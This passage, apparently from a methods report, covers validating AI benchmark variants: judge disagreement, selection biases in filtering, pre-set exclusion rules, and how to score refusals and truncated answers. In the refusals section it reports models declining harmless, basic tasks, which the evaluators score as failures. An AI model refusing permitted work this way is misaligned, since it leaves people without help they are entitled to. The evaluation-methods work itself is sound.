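People are the best judges of meaning, but they can miss faults too, especially if they read an item with the answer key in front of them. When people tried the 315 original prompts for *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave 248 wrong answers. A reviewer who compared these with the key blamed the person for 244 and the prompt or key for four. Yet the later audit discarded nearly half of the families that had passed the human test. This is partly because the audit also covered grading problems and the variants, which nobody had tried to solve. Even so, if people make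 few errors on a family's original prompt, that is only weak evidence that the family is sound.

Model judges can read every variant at little cost, but they disagree with each other. In *RefusalBench*, the models that wrote the altered questions also checked them. On one test set they approved 91.0 per cent of their own questions and 82.1 per cent of other models', although Claude 4 Sonnet approved only 75.7 per cent of its own. Cohen's kappa between checkers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

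The number of variants that survive filtering can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Faghih and colleagues filtered paraphrases of GSM8K problems with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, which left an average of 8.4 per problem. Also requiring GPT-5's approval reduced the average to 7.3, while requiring GPT-5.4-mini's instead reduced it to 4.4. Requiring several judges to agree removes more faulty variants but also more sound ones, and it probably favours the most cautious rewordings, which are the least likely to reveal a weakness.

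A judge's verdict can also depend on how the evaluator words the request. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models that graded other models' output, run with almost no sampling randomness. Repeated runs of the same request agreed at 0.89 on a similar kappa scale. Across five wordings of the request, agreement fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, depending on the averaging method. These judges mostly rated answer quality, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging whether two questions are equivalent.

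Some of that instability may come from wordings that differ in meaning. For example, "clear and easy to comprehend" in one version is a higher standard for a response than "understandable" in another. Human annotators gave the pairs of wordings an average score of 76 out of 100 for setting the same task. A standard software measure of similarity gave them about 0.93 out of 1 but did not predict which pairs would lead to the same verdicts, so a high score on it doesn't show that one wording is a paraphrase of another.

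An entailment check uses a small model to estimate whether one text follows from another. If each follows from the other, the two should mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues combined this two-way check with a model judge, and people agreed with the combined filter on 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs. Entailment checks suit statements better than questions, because questions don't assert anything. They may also rely on shared words, as BERT did, and texts with the same words can differ in meaning. If Mia starts with 36 pens, she has 31 after "Mia gives Sam 5 pens" but 41 after "Sam gives Mia 5 pens".

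Rule-based checks can recompute an answer, confirm that every number survived a rewording, or reject certain substitutions. They give the same result every time, and an evaluator can write them before running any model. But they fail on cases their author did not foresee. A rule requiring every number to survive would accept the reversed gift and reject "a dozen" as a rewording of "12".

These methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Rules can check numbers and keys, and model judges can sort the rest. People can then read random samples of both the accepted and the rejected variants, because only the rejected sample shows which sound variants the filter throws away. The samples need to be fairly large, because even two faulty paraphrases out of 50, as in the audit of GPT-OSS, are compatible with a true fault rate as high as 14 per cent.

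### Two opposite biases

Evaluators can protect almost any capability claim from refutation by discarding variants because a model failed them, but keeping variants because models failed them makes the models look more fragile than they are.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 sound variants. A model always gets 800 right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, so its true accuracy is 90 per cent. One completion per variant yields about 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The reviewers are too strict and would reject 30 per cent of any sound variants they checked.

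| What the evaluator does | Variants scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 90% |
| Has every variant reviewed | 700 | 90% |
| Has only the failed variants reviewed | 970 | 93% |
| Discards every failed variant | 900 | 100% |
| Keeps only variants failed at least once in four trial runs, then runs them afresh | About 188 | 50% |

Overly strict reviewers don't distort the average if they review every variant, because they remove successes and failures in proportion. If they review only the failures, the score rises even when each rejection looks reasonable. The evaluator could claim 95 per cent reliability by rejecting only 53 of the 100 failures.

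In the last row, the filter removes all 800 variants that the model always gets right, leaving only the hard ones. This bias depends on the variants differing in difficulty. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of success on each variant, the filter would keep about 344 of them, and fresh completions would still score 90 per cent. But an evaluator who reused the trial completions would get 71 per cent, because the filter keeps only variants with at least one failure among those completions.

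Both biases can affect the same benchmark. Two filters make *Humanity's First Exam* harder. At least one trial model had to fail each variant, and Kelly and colleagues cut one variant from each family, choosing one that models usually passed if none was faulty. Other choices can raise scores. The models' outputs informed the audit, and the check on grading covered only answers marked wrong, so it could find right answers that the grader had rejected but not wrong answers that it had accepted. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the filtering and the influence of model outputs, and point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so it would be unsafe to assume that they cancel out.

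Selecting original questions by whether models answered them correctly can also distort results. For one of their test sets, Muhamed and colleagues started from questions that all the frontier models they evaluated had answered correctly, so that a later failure would be due to the alteration. But some of those correct answers may have been lucky. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would have a perfect record on the selected questions, then score about 90 per cent if asked them again. The evaluator could mistake that 10-point drop for an effect of the alteration unless the baseline comes from fresh completions of the originals.

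Choosing hard variants is reasonable when the aim is to find weaknesses or tell strong models apart. The evaluator should then report the score as performance on prompts selected for difficulty.

### Deciding before the results are in

The simplest protection is to write the exclusion rules before seeing any results. One part of the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* uses 108 pairs of questions about values, each an original and a rewording. Before they had model results, Chidichimo and colleagues fixed a list of substitutions that change a question's scope or strength, such as "everyone" for "citizens" or "necessary" for "should". The list excluded 19 pairs and left 89 for the main score. They also scored all 108 to check how much the exclusions mattered.

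On the 89 pairs, eight of the nine models gave the same answer to both wordings every time. If those models had changed their answers on every excluded pair, their agreement over all 108 would be about 82 per cent, counting each pair once. The 19 exclusions could therefore change the score considerably, so it helps to have both scores. The researchers describe their list as a rule-based screen and not a human rating of equivalence, so some of the 89 pairs may still differ in meaning. They kept fixed internal plans but did not register them publicly, so outsiders cannot verify the order of events.

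Reviewers also shouldn't know how the models answered. They can receive a mixture of variants that models passed and failed, and solve each one before seeing the key. If a reviewer's answer differs from the key, the evaluator can show them the key and ask whether they accept it. This helps distinguish a faulty variant from a reviewer's mistake. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty, even though the question was sound.

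People should be tested on both the variants and the originals, to see whether they find the variants as easy. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 original prompts and 408 variants. Four attempts at each variant would produce 1,632 answers and take between 27 and 54 hours at one or two minutes per answer, which is a modest amount of work for a benchmark of this size.

When doubts remain, the evaluator can report scores with and without the disputed items. Kelly and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind between the 86 final families in which all four people had solved the original prompt and the other 50, in which three of the four had. Across the 18 models, family pass^4 averaged 64.0 per cent on the first group and 66.8 per cent on the second. If hidden ambiguity in the original prompts explained the models' failures, the models should have done better on the first group.

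Some problems appear only in the results. Chidichimo and colleagues wrote extra rules for reading answers after seeing the formats that models had used. In one round of rescoring, these rules recovered 2,179 answers that the software had treated as invalid, 2,119 of them from Mistral's model. A late change that helps one model so much deserves suspicion, but the researchers applied the rules to all nine models. The software also read the models' answers without using the human answers it would later score them against, so the change did not favour correct answers.

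### When nearly every model fails one variant

In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. Reviewers had checked the family and found its logic consistent and its answer key unambiguous. The models' results alone can't show whether the reviewers missed something.

Thirty of the 108 completions on that variant matched the key. If the three models that didn't fail matched it all six times, they supplied 18 of these. So many matches would be unlikely if the key were wrong, unless the question has only a few possible answers. Ambiguity is harder to rule out, because the key may be one of two defensible answers.

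A variant probably has a hidden flaw if most models give the same wrong answer and people who haven't seen the key also give that answer or can defend it. Agreement among models isn't enough to show a flaw, because they may share a shortcut. Kelly and colleagues' AI judge attributed 8 per cent of wrong answers to models solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. Exam boards also suspect a question when the best candidates do worse on it than the weakest, and an evaluator can look for the same pattern among models.

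A real weakness should reappear in new items that make the same demand. The AI judge linked 16 per cent of failed cases to objects that were partly hidden or overlapping. An evaluator who suspects that overlap causes the failures in this family can redraw the picture with several degrees of overlap and test both models and people on every version. If people answer every version correctly but the models improve steadily as the overlap shrinks, the models have a weakness with overlap. If people start to disagree when the overlap is large, the original picture was probably unclear.

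A variant may reveal a real weakness that the claim doesn't cover. Someone who claims that a model can follow directions on a clear map could report results for maps with overlapping objects separately, provided the claim excluded such maps before the test.

Until someone runs these checks, the variant should stay in the main score, marked as disputed. One family out of 136 can change a model's family score by at most 0.7 points, but routinely removing such variants would have a much larger effect. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failed completions, so dropping the worst prompt from each family would remove many of the failures the benchmark was built to find.

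### Refusals, cut-off answers and other non-attempts

A completion may contain no answer because the model refused, it reached its length limit, or the testing software failed. Whether a missing answer counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A refusal is a failure if the claim is that a customer will get a correct answer, but Harding and Sharadin's protocol treats it as missing data if the claim is about what the model can do when it tries.

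A software fault isn't evidence about the model under either claim, so the evaluator should run the request again. Chidichimo and colleagues allowed every model one identical retry after an empty output. An answer cut off at the length limit is a failure if the claim includes that limit. Otherwise, the evaluator can raise the limit and try again.

Non-answers were rare in *Humanity's First Exam*. Of 5,823 failed completions, 95 per cent were wrong answers, 3 per cent were refusals and 2 per cent were cut off. But a single non-answer can make a whole family fail when every variant must be answered correctly. The table gives percentages for the four models most affected, with family pass^4 in the last two columns.

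| Model | Completions refused | Completions cut off | Non-answers count as failures | Non-answers count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of space in only 2 per cent of its completions, but those completions came from nearly 15 per cent of the families. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures in their main score because they think a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. With the generous scoring, only three pairs of neighbouring models would swap places in the ranking.

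Leaving out non-answers assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it tends to decline the hard questions. Bounds avoid the assumption. If a model answers a fraction v of the questions and gets a fraction s of those right, its success rate on the full set lies between

v·s  and  v·s + (1 − v)

The lower bound counts every missing answer as wrong, and the upper bound counts them all as right. For the model that refused 40 of 100 sums and got 57 of the other 60 right, the bounds are 57 and 97 per cent. Its 95 per cent success rate on attempts is near the top of that range, so it may overstate how well the model would do on all 100.

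Chidichimo and colleagues used such bounds to check whether extra information about a person improved a model's predictions of that person's answers. Of 270 comparisons, 117 showed a clear difference when the researchers used only the questions answered under both conditions. In 15 of those 117, the direction was no longer clear once they allowed for the missing answers.

On an unanswerable variant, the evaluator also has to check why the model gave no answer. If the reply points out that the problem doesn't state how many pens Mia gave away, the model has found the gap. If a safety filter blocks the reply, or the model reaches its length limit before answering, the result gives no evidence that the model found the gap.
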